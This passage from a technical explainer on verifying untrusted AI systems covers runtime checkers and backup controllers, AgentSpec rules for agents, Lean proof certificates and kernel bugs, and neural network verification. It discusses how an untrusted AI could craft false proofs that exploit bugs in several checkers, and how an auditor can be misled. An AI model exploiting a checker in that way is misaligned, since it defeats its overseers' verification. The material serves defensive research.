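The check must also extend far enough into the future. In this encounter it has to cover about 33 seconds, until the aircraft have passed each other. If it covered only 20 seconds, a proposal to hold course for that long would pass, because the aircraft would still be 2,000 m apart at the end. But a 30° turn at that point might leave only 347 m between them.

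The recoverability condition makes a short horizon safe. Suppose the backup controller can make a verified 60° turn to the right. If the other aircraft turns 10°, a gap of *g* leaves a separation of *g* × sin 25°, which is at least 500 m when *g* is at least 1,183 m. The checker can therefore approve any plan that ends with a gap larger than 1,183 m, because the backup could still handle whatever came next.

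Now suppose the checker runs once a second, and the policy only ever proposes to hold course for one more second. After 24 seconds the gap is 1,400 m. Another second would reduce it to 1,250 m, so the checker accepts the proposal. A second later, the next proposal would reduce the gap to 1,100 m, so the checker rejects it. The backup controller therefore turns at 1,250 m, and the aircraft pass 528 m apart.

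Checking one second at a time thus allows our aircraft to fly straight for 25 seconds, although checking the whole plan ruled out waiting 15 seconds and then turning 30°. Both methods keep the required distance under the same model, but the step-by-step check does so with a sharp emergency turn that leaves 28 m to spare. Checking the whole plan reveals the problem when the aircraft are 5 km apart and a gentler plan is still available. It makes sense to check the whole plan before it starts and keep checking while it runs.

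Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that operators could approve an AI system for a limited period only, after which it would shut down or move to a safe mode unless the checker had approved it again. The system's behavior is also easier to verify over a shorter period.

### Rules for language-model agents

Agents built on large language models act through tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, such as run a program or transfer money. Each call passes through ordinary software before it takes effect, and that software is a natural place for a checker.

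AgentSpec is a small language for writing such checks, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed and tested. A rule has a trigger, one or more conditions, and a response. In their leading example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the agent might find another Bob among the user's colleagues. The rule is:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
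check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before any transfer, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not, it asks the user to confirm. It could instead stop the agent, carry out a different action chosen in advance, or have the language model examine its own decision.

The researchers tested AgentSpec on agents that run code, agents that control robots, and autonomous vehicles. The code tests covered 25 types of vulnerability, and the robot tests included hazards such as fire and electric shock. They also asked OpenAI's o1 model to write rules, to find out whether people could leave that work to an AI.

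| Type of agent | Main results with AgentSpec | Results with rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs code | Prevented over 90% of unsafe executions | Identified 87.26% of the risky code |
| Controls a robot | Eliminated all hazardous actions in 10 categories of task | Caught 70.96% of the hazards; 95.56% of its alarms were correct |
| Drives a vehicle | Obeyed the law in every scenario tested | Prevented law-breaking in 5 of 8 scenarios |

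The checks added only milliseconds of computing time, so speed is no obstacle to using them. When a person has to confirm a transfer, the agent has to wait much longer.

In the robot results for o1, about 29% of the hazards got past its rules, while only about one alarm in 22 was false. The rules blocked few harmless actions but missed too many dangerous ones to serve as the only protection. The perfect scores in the middle column are encouraging, but they apply to kinds of hazards the researchers had in mind, so they are weak evidence about a danger for which nobody has written a rule.

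AgentSpec also provides a different kind of guarantee from a shield. The bank rule checks the transfer and the recipient but does not predict what will happen next. A condition could use a world model, but the language does not require one, nor does it ensure that a safe course of action remains open after each approved step. An agent might therefore reach a bad state through a series of calls that each satisfy the rules. A rule that checks for the command that deletes files may also miss a program that deletes the same files in another way.

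Responses to a failed check differ in how far they can be trusted. Stopping the agent or carrying out a fixed action is predictable, and the fixed action can serve as a simple backup controller. Asking the language model to think again may well prevent mistakes, but it leaves the decision to the untrusted system.

### When rejection is dangerous

The harm done by rejecting an action depends on whether there is a safe alternative. In Sha's sorting system, a rejection only takes extra time. Sha also describes a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. The patient is a component that nobody can verify, so the pump has to be safe however they use the button. Refusing a dose may leave the patient in pain, but it prevents an overdose, so doing nothing is still fairly safe.

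Dalrymple and colleagues note that disabling a self-driving car's controller while someone is using the car would be dangerous, so the car needs a trustworthy backup system to bring it to a safe state. They propose that an autonomous vehicle meet a full specification in the situations it was designed for and a smaller core specification outside them. The backup system would maintain the core specification, and there could be several levels of backup. For example, a car might give up on reaching its destination but still avoid collisions while it pulled over.

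Safety then depends on what the core specification includes. If it only forbids hitting anything ahead, a checker could prove that the car can always satisfy it by braking hard, but on a motorway the car may then be hit from behind. To detect this risk, the engineers have to include the traffic behind the car in the world model and rear-end collisions in the specification, and then verify the backup manoeuvre as carefully as any other action.

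Even a small rate of false alarms matters if each one triggers a risky manoeuvre. A checker that runs ten times a second and wrongly rejects one safe action in a thousand would take over unnecessarily every 100 seconds on average. Engineers can reduce false alarms with a more accurate model or a more capable backup controller. They can also relax the limit, but this increases the number of dangerous actions that get through.

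A fixed limit on risk can even make things worse. Suppose that the checker rejects any action with more than a 1% chance of causing harm, the proposed action has a 2% chance, and the backup manoeuvre has a 5% chance. Rejecting the action more than doubles the danger. When no option is safe, the checker should compare the proposal with the backup:

reject *a* only if P(harm | *a*) > P(harm | backup).

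Dennis and colleagues built a comparison like this, but without probabilities, into their emergency pilot. The problem should not arise under the strict recoverability condition, because the system never leaves the states from which the backup is safe. But a real system may start outside those states, or an event left out of the model may push it out.

An incorrect world model can also be a problem for the backup controller. Dalrymple and colleagues would have the system switch to its backup if monitoring suggests that the world model is wrong, and Ammann includes this kind of monitoring among the tools that ARIA's programme is meant to develop. But engineers verify the backup controller against a model too. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how a system responds to commands, and that a Simplex design made for the undamaged system may then fail.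 For example, a pilot with a damaged wing can't rely on an emergency turn that was verified for an intact one. The backup therefore has to work under weaker assumptions than the controller it replaces, as Dalrymple and colleagues ask in their vehicle example.

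## How proof certificates from an untrusted system are checked

In the head-on encounter between two aircraft, the checker calculated the closest approach itself, using one line of trigonometry. When a harder question would take more computing than the checker has time for, the proposer can supply a proof certificate with its output, so that the checker only has to confirm the certificate. Finding a proof may take insight or an enormous search, but a short program can check that each step follows a fixed rule, without knowing who or what wrote the proof.

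### Answers that come with evidence

A certifying algorithm is a program that justifies each of its answers. Suppose it must divide wedding guests between two rooms so that no two enemies share a room. Mehlhorn's *Certifying Algorithms* uses the abstract version of this problem, colouring the points of a network with two colours so that linked points differ. If a division exists, the program outputs it, and the checker looks at each pair of enemies once. If none exists, the program outputs a ring with an odd number of guests in which each is an enemy of the next. In a ring of five, if the first guest goes in room 1, the second must go in room 2, and so on, which puts the fifth in room 1 with the first. Those two are enemies, so no division can work.

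The program takes an input *x* and returns an answer *y* with a witness *w*. The checker accepts *y* only if *w* shows that it is the right answer for *x*. A bug in the program can then cause an answer to be rejected, but it can't make the checker accept a wrong one. Mehlhorn traces the idea to al-Khwarizmi's work on multiplication, and in 1995 he and Stefan Näher made it the design principle of LEDA, a large library of algorithms.

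Some true answers have no short certificate. A chess program can instantly name a winning move, but a certificate that the move beats every possible reply might have to cover an astronomical number of games.

### Code that carries its own proof

George Necula's proof-carrying code (1997) applied the same principle to programs from strangers. An operating system may want to run someone else's packet filter, a short program that decides which network messages to pass on. Supervising every memory access would slow the filter down. In Necula's scheme, the operating system publishes a safety policy, and the supplier attaches a formal proof that the code obeys it. The operating system then does the following:

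1. It reads the code and derives a logical formula which, if true, guarantees that the code obeys the policy.
2. It checks that the attached proof is a proof of exactly that formula.
3. If so, it runs the code at full speed, with no further safety checks.

Suppose the policy allows a filter to read byte *i* of an *n*-byte message only if 0 ≤ *i* < *n*, and every message has at least 64 bytes. For a filter that reads byte 12, the formula to prove is *n* ≥ 64 → 0 ≤ 12 < *n*, which takes a step or two. If an attacker changes the filter to read byte 80, the operating system derives *n* ≥ 64 → 0 ≤ 80 < *n*. This is false for a 64-byte message, so no valid proof exists. The operating system doesn't need a digital signature because it doesn't rely on where the code came from.

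The proof is about the code, so the code has to be open to analysis, but its author can remain a black box. Early experiments with packet filters, written by hand in assembly language, showed that checking the proofs was easy and that the main practical difficulty was producing them. AI systems have recently begun to take over that work.

### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Lean is one of the most widely used. Its chief architect describes it as having a small trusted kernel and proofs that other programs can check independently (de Moura, 2026, *The State of Lean*).

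In Lean, a statement is a type, like "whole number" or "list" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean's kernel checks that each function in the expression receives the type of input it requires. If the type of the whole expression matches the theorem, the kernel accepts the proof.

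Users rarely write these expressions by hand. They rely on search procedures and, increasingly, language models. They don't have to trust these tools, because a mistake produces an expression of the wrong type, which the kernel rejects.

Readers still have to check that the theorem states the right thing and see what assumptions its proof relies on. Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing proof so that they can work on the rest of a file. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, therefore counts a certificate as valid only if the kernel accepts it, it contains no "sorry", and it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and openly declared assumptions.

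### Faults in the kernel

A kernel is itself a program, and a bug that lets someone prove False lets them prove anything. Users of Lean 3, the previous version, never reported such a bug in its kernel. In July and September 2026, people working with AI models found several in Lean 4. The table describes them, following the release notes of Lean (2026).

| Fixed | Fault | Found by | Did other checks catch it? |
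|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel accepted a definition containing a variable that nothing defined | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, the tool recommended for possibly dishonest proofs |
| 28 July | The kernel failed to check some arguments in nested data types | Ramana Kumar | Yes, the current version of a separate kernel, nanoda |
| 14 September | The answer to one comparison could depend on which comparisons came before | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Yes, nanoda |
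| 14 September | The kernel let through a term it could not classify instead of rejecting it | The same | Not nanoda; probably a third kernel, lean4lean |
| 14 September | A 32-bit counter could overflow and corrupt memory | The same | Yes, any kernel that does not run on Lean's own runtime software |

A supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture exposed the July fault in nested data types. The conjecture, an open problem, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July Kumar published the disproof, produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour.

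The developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, adds that the false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda. Nanoda is a separate program, written in another language, and it did check the arguments that Lean's kernel missed. But an unrelated bug let the old version accept the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

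A second checker adds less protection when the untrusted system searches for false proofs that both checkers will accept. If each checker wrongly accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. That estimate is reasonable for false proofs produced by accident, but not for ones chosen to exploit bugs in both checkers. The system would still have to find two bugs instead of one.

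The three faults fixed in September all required deliberately constructed input, so Lean's developers regard them as irrelevant to people who check only their own work. But they matter for proofs from an untrusted source, which guaranteed safe AI is designed to handle. The developers also added defensive checks. For instance, the kernel now rechecks the computation rules it generates for each new data type, and by default it does not calculate numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, ranks them primarily by how many false proofs they accept.

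The trusted base includes more than the kernel. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, showed a few nonsensical lines that Lean marked as a correct proof of the theorem. The fault was in a function that extracts pieces of text, not in the kernel's logic, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

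The case for small kernels still holds despite these bugs. People found and fixed them quickly because the relevant code was short and public, and because a proof of False is unmistakable evidence of a fault. However, AI models can now find such bugs, so anyone checking proofs from a capable AI should expect it to be able to exploit kernel bugs.

### Mathematics with and without certificates

OpenAI has published AI-written mathematics both with and without formal proofs. In August 2026 it released ten results by an internal model, each with a proof in Lean. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model generated the arguments, and OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that the document is 249 pages long and covers problems that, by OpenAI's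 account, had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

The release of 6 October was much larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. The average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

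The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, which affected the other two, and that OpenAI also revised 14 more. A kernel would reject a formal version of an argument with such an error. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs without Lean versions.

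A human referee who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years to check all 722. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first.

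A certificate shows that the formal theorem is proved, but not that the accompanying explanation is correct. In September an OpenAI model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI says the solution took 88 hours to find and another 17 to formalise and verify. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but Lean's kernel never checked the argument in the paper.

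Other developers are building systems for the same task. Axiom Math's prover led the Lean leaderboard for hard formalisation problems at the start of September 2026, with 264 solved.

### Programs with proofs

AI systems can also write a program together with a proof that it meets a specification. In Dafny, a programming language made for this purpose, the programmer states what each function requires and guarantees and adds hints, and an automated solver fills in the remaining steps. Verus works similarly for Rust programs. In Lean, the author normally has to supply more of the proof, but its kernel checks all of it. Someone who relies on Dafny or Verus has to trust the solver and the software that translates programs into formulas for it.

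Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark in September 2025 with 12,504 specifications in the three languages. Off-the-shelf language models produced a verified program for 82% of the Dafny specifications, 44% of the Verus ones and 27% of the Lean ones. The problems differed between languages, so only part of the gap reflects the languages themselves. On the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models released in 2026 probably do better.

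A failed attempt wastes computing time but does no other harm, because the checker rejects it. If a model succeeds 27% of the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts will produce at least one verified program about 96% of the time. In practice, attempts at the same problem tend to fail for the same reason, so repetition helps less than this. But a system that is often wrong can still be useful, as long as the checker is reliable and the specification is right.

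### Certificates for an agent's actions

An agent that books flights or pays invoices could attach a proof to each action. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes translating the policy that the action must satisfy into arithmetic, where zero means true and any positive number means false. The equation *s* = *t* becomes (*s* − *t*)². "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if every one of them is zero. "Or" becomes multiplication.

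Take the policy "pay supplier 7, and pay either 50 or 60 pounds". With supplier *r* and amount *a*, it becomes

(*r* − 7)² + (*a* − 50)² × (*a* − 60)².

A £60 payment to supplier 7 gives 0, so it complies. A £55 payment to the same supplier gives 25 × 25 = 625, and a £50 payment to supplier 8 gives 1, so both fail.

In this example the receiver needs no certificate because it could do the sum itself. A certificate is useful when the calculation is long or the data are private. The agent would then use existing cryptographic methods to produce a short proof that the expression equals zero, and the receiver could check the proof without repeating the calculation or, if necessary, seeing the data. Each certificate would identify the policy, the action and the approved settings of the proof system. If the proof failed, the receiver would refuse the action.

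Gabbay compares this to proof-carrying code but notes that Necula's proofs concern the code that will run, while these concern a single action, so the agent that chose the action can be a black box. The guarantee is slightly weaker than Lean's because it depends on cryptographic assumptions and leaves a small probability that a false claim passes. Whoever relies on it must also trust the translation from policy to arithmetic. The proposal is still mostly mathematics, and Gabbay lists measuring the resources needed to produce the proofs as future work.

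Koomullil, of the company Ascendr, has tested a related design that leaves the language model unverified and has Lean check the structured computations around it. In one example, a medical assistant reports 95% support for a recommendation even though the drug's official label contradicts one of the claims in it. The design includes a gate that provably blocks any answer in which the contradicted claims carry too much weight.

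In a test on public question-answering data, the gate caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of them to catch as many contradictions. The theorem about the gate is conditional because the gate relies on a machine-learning component to decide whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim. If that component misjudges, the gate correctly processes a mistaken judgment. Koomullil also revised the hypotheses for this test several times before the final run.

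In the agent test, which ran in an isolated file system, Lean had to confirm that a list of written conditions held before each action. This blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil injected, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden commands, and it blocked no harmless ones. Koomullil had set a target of 95%. The logs showed which conditions would have to be extended to stop the remaining attacks, so the shortfall came from an incomplete specification, not an error in the proofs. The test was small and run by the system's own designer, but it is plausible that the proofs added no protection against dangers the conditions did not cover.

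### Certificates under uncertainty

These certificates do not account for randomness in the system's environment. For a robot or an aircraft, the best available guarantee is usually a bound on the probability of failure, and a function can serve as the certificate for that bound.

In a simple example, a system's position moves up one with probability 1/4 and down one with probability 3/4. It starts at 1, succeeds if it reaches 0, and fails if it reaches 6. The proposer supplies the function *V*(*x*) = 3ˣ and claims that its average value never rises. The checker tests this claim at each position where the system can still move, rather than estimating the probability of failure by simulating many runs.

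| Position *x* | *V*(*x*) | Average value after one move: ¼ *V*(*x* + 1) + ¾ *V*(*x* − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.25 + 0.75 = 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.75 + 2.25 = 9 |
| 3 | 27 | 20.25 + 6.75 = 27 |
| 4 | 81 | 60.75 + 20.25 = 81 |
| 5 | 243 | 182.25 + 60.75 = 243 |

All five equalities hold. Since *V* starts at 3 and its average never rises, its average over all possible runs is at most 3 after any number of moves. A run that fails ends with *V* = 3⁶ = 729, and *V* is never negative, so if a fraction *p* of the runs fail, the average is at least 729*p*. Therefore 729*p* ≤ 3, and *p* is at most 3/729, or about 0.41%.

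A supermartingale is a quantity whose average never rises. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that any non-negative supermartingale starting at *v* has a probability of at most *v*/*c* of ever reaching *c*. This bound holds for runs of any length, whereas a guarantee that allows some probability of failure at each step, like the (1 − ε)ⁿ formula of Dalrymple and colleagues, gets weaker as the number of steps grows.

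The exact probability of failure in the example is 2/728, or 0.27%. The certified bound is higher because it counts successful runs as adding nothing to the average of *V*, although they end with *V* = 1. A better proposer could submit *V*(*x*) = 3ˣ − 1, which passes the same five tests. This function starts at 2 and ends at 0 for a success or 728 for a failure, so its bound is exactly 2/728.

A false claim fails this test. For example, if the proposer submitted 4ˣ, the bound would be 4/4,096, or about 0.1%, which is lower than the true probability. The checker would reject it because at position 1 the function's average value after one move would be 4 + 0.75 = 4.75, which is more than its current value of 4.

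The certificate is only as reliable as the probabilities in the world model. If the system really moved up with probability 0.4, it would fail 4.8% of the time, more than ten times the certified bound, even though all five equalities would still be correct for the model.

So far the certificate shows only that failure is unlikely. To show that the system will probably reach its goal, the function must also fall on average by at least a fixed amount at every step until the system gets there. Because the function can't be negative, it can't keep falling forever, so a run that avoids failure must eventually succeed. Researchers call such a function a reach-avoid supermartingale. In the example, *V*(*x*) = 2ˣ qualifies, because its average falls by an eighth with each move. It starts at 2 and reaches 64 at the point of failure, so the probability of success is at least 1 − 2/64, or 96.9%. This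 bound is looser than the previous one, but it covers both avoiding failure and reaching the goal.

### Training a network to find the function

Nobody can guess a suitable function for most real systems. Researchers therefore train a neural network to represent it, and sometimes train the controller at the same time. The usual procedure alternates between a learner and a checker:

1. The learner samples some states and adjusts the network to reduce violations of the conditions. For the condition that *V* must fall by at least ε on average, each sampled state *x* adds a penalty of max(0, E[*V*(next state)] − *V*(*x*) + ε).
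2. The checker tests whether the conditions hold at every state, including all those between the samples.
3. If the checker finds states where they fail, the learner adds these to its samples and continues training.
4. If the checker finds none, the network becomes the certificate.

The second step is harder than in the example, because position and speed can take infinitely many values. One method is to divide the state space into small cells, test the centre of each and allow for how much the result could change within the cell. If *V* falls by 0.05 more than required at the centre, and the checker can prove that this margin changes by at most 0.03 within the cell, then the condition holds throughout the cell. If the margin could change by 0.08, the checker would have to split the cell into smaller ones and test again.

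The same procedure works for systems without randomness. A Lyapunov function always decreases as the system moves and reaches its minimum at the goal, much as a pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still. A barrier function separates safe states from unsafe ones. For example, it might be negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one, and the checker confirms that no permitted move takes it from negative to positive.

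The number of cells limits how large a system can be checked. A pendulum's state consists of two numbers, an angle and a speed, so a grid with 100 cells along each dimension has 10,000 cells. A drone flying in a vertical plane has a state of six numbers and would need 10¹² cells. In 2023, Đorđe Žikelić and colleagues certified reach-avoid guarantees for three small control tasks under random disturbance, each with a two-number state. In 2024, Lujie Yang and colleagues verified a neural controller and Lyapunov function for the drone, but without random disturbance. The tool they used calculates bounds on a network's outputs over whole regions instead of relying on a uniform grid.

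These certificates are less convenient than a Lean proof. A failed search for one does not mean that the system is unsafe, since a different network might have supplied a valid function. The checker also has to calculate reliable bounds on a neural network, allowing for rounding errors, which takes a much more complicated program than checking logical steps. If the controller is also a network, the checker needs its weights, as it does for any guarantee about a whole policy.

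## Views between the two: verify the network, or keep a symbolic decider above it

To confirm a certificate for a neural controller, a checker has to prove something about the network's weights. Some researchers do this for networks in general and don't accept that a learned system must remain a black box. Others accept that learned parts are opaque, but leave the important choices to a BDI agent and use networks for perception, control or suggestions.

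### A network as a set of constraints

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs and outputs max(0, *z*), so it passes on a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Because each unit's output is linear in *z* on either side of zero, the whole network computes a function made of linear pieces, which makes exact analysis possible.

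Take a network with one input *x*, between 0 and 4, and two units:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x* − 1), *h*₂ = max(0, 3 − *x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

Suppose the specification is *y* ≤ 4. The verifier searches for a value of *x* between 0 and 4 that satisfies these equations but violates the specification by giving *y* > 4. Solvers handle linear constraints quickly. Only the two max functions are nonlinear, and each splits into two linear cases. Either the unit is on, with a sum of at least 0 and an output equal to that sum, or it is off and outputs 0. Two units therefore give four combinations.

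| Units | Values of *x* | Output *y* | Largest *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1 to 3 | (*x* − 1) + (3 − *x*) = 2 | 2 |
| Only the first on | 3 to 4 | *x* − 1 | 3 |
| Only the second on | 0 to 1 | 3 − *x* | 3 |
| Both off | At most 1 and at least 3 | Impossible | None |

The output never exceeds 3, so the specification holds for all infinitely many values of *x*. If the specification were *y* ≤ 2.5, the solver would return a counterexample such as *x* = 4, where *y* = 3.

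Every additional unit can double the number of combinations, and 300 units could have about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by calculating bounds on the units' outputs. In the example, each unit outputs at most 3, so *y* is at most 6. This bound is too loose, because the two units never reach 3 together. The verifier can improve it by splitting the range of *x* in half. Between 0 and 2, the first unit outputs at most 1 and the second at most 3. Between 2 and 4, the limits are swapped. In both halves *y* is at most 4, which proves the specification without checking the four combinations. This method is called branch and bound, and the best current tools use it with tighter bounds.

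### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which extends a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Reluplex lets units temporarily violate the max rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when the repairs keep failing.

They tested it on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs. Its five inputs describe the encounter, including the distance between the aircraft and their speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. One of the ten properties covers a case like the head-on encounter in the first section. If the other aircraft is nearby, directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The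 original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

At an annual competition in July 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. The table gives its results on five sets of queries.

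| What the property requires | Parameters per network | Time limit per query | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu gives suitable advice | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| A sentence keeps its label when reworded | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| A small photograph keeps its label when the pixels change slightly | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
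| The same, for small vision transformers | Up to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| The same, for VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved every VGG16 property and left more than a third of the transformer properties unsettled. Transformers, the design behind most language models, contain functions that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Difficulty also depends on how much the input may vary, and some of the VGG16 queries allow only a single pixel to change.

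Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. A false claim of proof would probably have gone unnoticed, because the set's designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples. ACT received ten penalties for incorrect results elsewhere in the competition.

Developers can make verification easier by training a network to be provably robust, but the network then loses accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers with current methods of this kind. On a standard set of small photographs, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 8/255 of its range, the better of two networks labelled 58% correctly, and the verifier could confirm robustness for at most 35%.

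The verifiers are also part of the trusted base. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. Verifiers also often assume exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds at each step, so a result close to the limit may not hold for the deployed network. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require any tool that claims a property holds to supply a proof that a separate program can check. Such proofs may become more necessary as AI systems write more of the verifiers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was created in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code and received no penalties for incorrect results.

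### Why the properties concern inputs and outputs

A specification needs terms with a known meaning, and in a network usually only the inputs and outputs have one. The inputs of ACAS Xu are quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers can describe a class of encounters and state what advice is acceptable. Such a specification covers the network's outputs, but not any beliefs behind them.

No formula over pixels defines "a photograph of a pedestrian", so researchers take one labelled photograph and require the network to give the same label to every image within a small distance of it. A proof covers infinitely many images, but they all look almost the same, so it does not apply to a photograph of the same pedestrian from another angle.

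The sentence properties have a similar limit. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a much smaller network then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The verifier checks the small network on a box that contains the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. It doesn't check the language model that produced those lists.

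The obvious specification for a whole language model would cover every possible prompt. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of prompts grows exponentially with their length, and a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of length ten. A practical proof must restrict the prompts to a set with a compact description, such as those that fit a given grammar, and use some knowledge of the model's structure.

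### Proofs that use a network's mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out which algorithm a network has learned. If they succeed, a proof can follow the algorithm instead of trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a tiny transformer with about 8,000 parameters, trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 versions from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

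The transformer gives each number a share of its attention and mostly copies the number with the largest share. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 45, the 45 gets almost 500 times as much attention as the 40. If they are 44 and 45, the ratio is only about 3.4, and small irregularities in the weights matter more.

Each proof consists of a program that uses the weights to calculate a lower limit on the network's accuracy, and a mathematical argument that this limit never exceeds the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions, which use the mechanism to different degrees, and the table compares three of them.

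| How the proof treats the transformer | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| As a black box, run on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| As three separate paths, each checked exhaustively | 34 million | 95.3% |
| As the mechanism described above, with less exhaustive checking | 2 million | 70.2% |

A mistaken interpretation lowers the accuracy that can be proved, but it can't make the proof false, because the program uses the worst case for everything the interpretation leaves unexplained. People could therefore accept interpretations from an untrusted source, as they can with formal proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also presents the method as a way to assess explanations, because a more faithful explanation leads to a tighter bound.

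The worst-case assumption also makes the method hard to extend. Irregularities that mostly cancel out when the network runs can add up in the proof, and this gets worse as the network gains more parts. Gross and colleagues consider this problem a key obstacle. Average accuracy is also a weak safety property because it doesn't specify which inputs fail.

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, worked with language models of up to 3 billion parameters but established much less about them. BlockCert produces a stand-in for each block in a transformer's stack, with a certificate that records how closely the two agree on a fixed set of prompts, only two in one test. In the experiments, the stand-ins were copies of the original blocks with the same weights, so they were no easier to understand. Andric describes the certificates as empirical evidence and does not claim that they cover other prompts.

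BlockCert also includes a theorem, proved in Lean, for combining the errors of the blocks. If block *i* differs from its stand-in by at most ε*ᵢ* on every input, and neither version of block *j* magnifies a difference in its input by more than a factor *Lⱼ*, then

total error ≤ Σ*ᵢ* (ε*ᵢ* × the product of *Lⱼ* over all later blocks *j*).

Suppose there are 20 blocks with an error of 0.01 each. The total error is at most 0.2 if every factor is 1, but if every factor is 2, the bound exceeds 10,000 and is useless. Andric could not prove that the factors are small for real models and measured the errors only on the chosen prompts, so the theorem's conclusion remains conditional.

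Later work has proved narrower statements about sets of inputs. Interpretability researchers often train a simpler network to imitate part of a language model, then check which of the simpler network's labelled features are active. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows how this can mislead an auditor. For one request, the active features concern growing a pathogen. Replacing a few words with synonyms changes the active features to ones about workplace culture, although the request still means the same thing.

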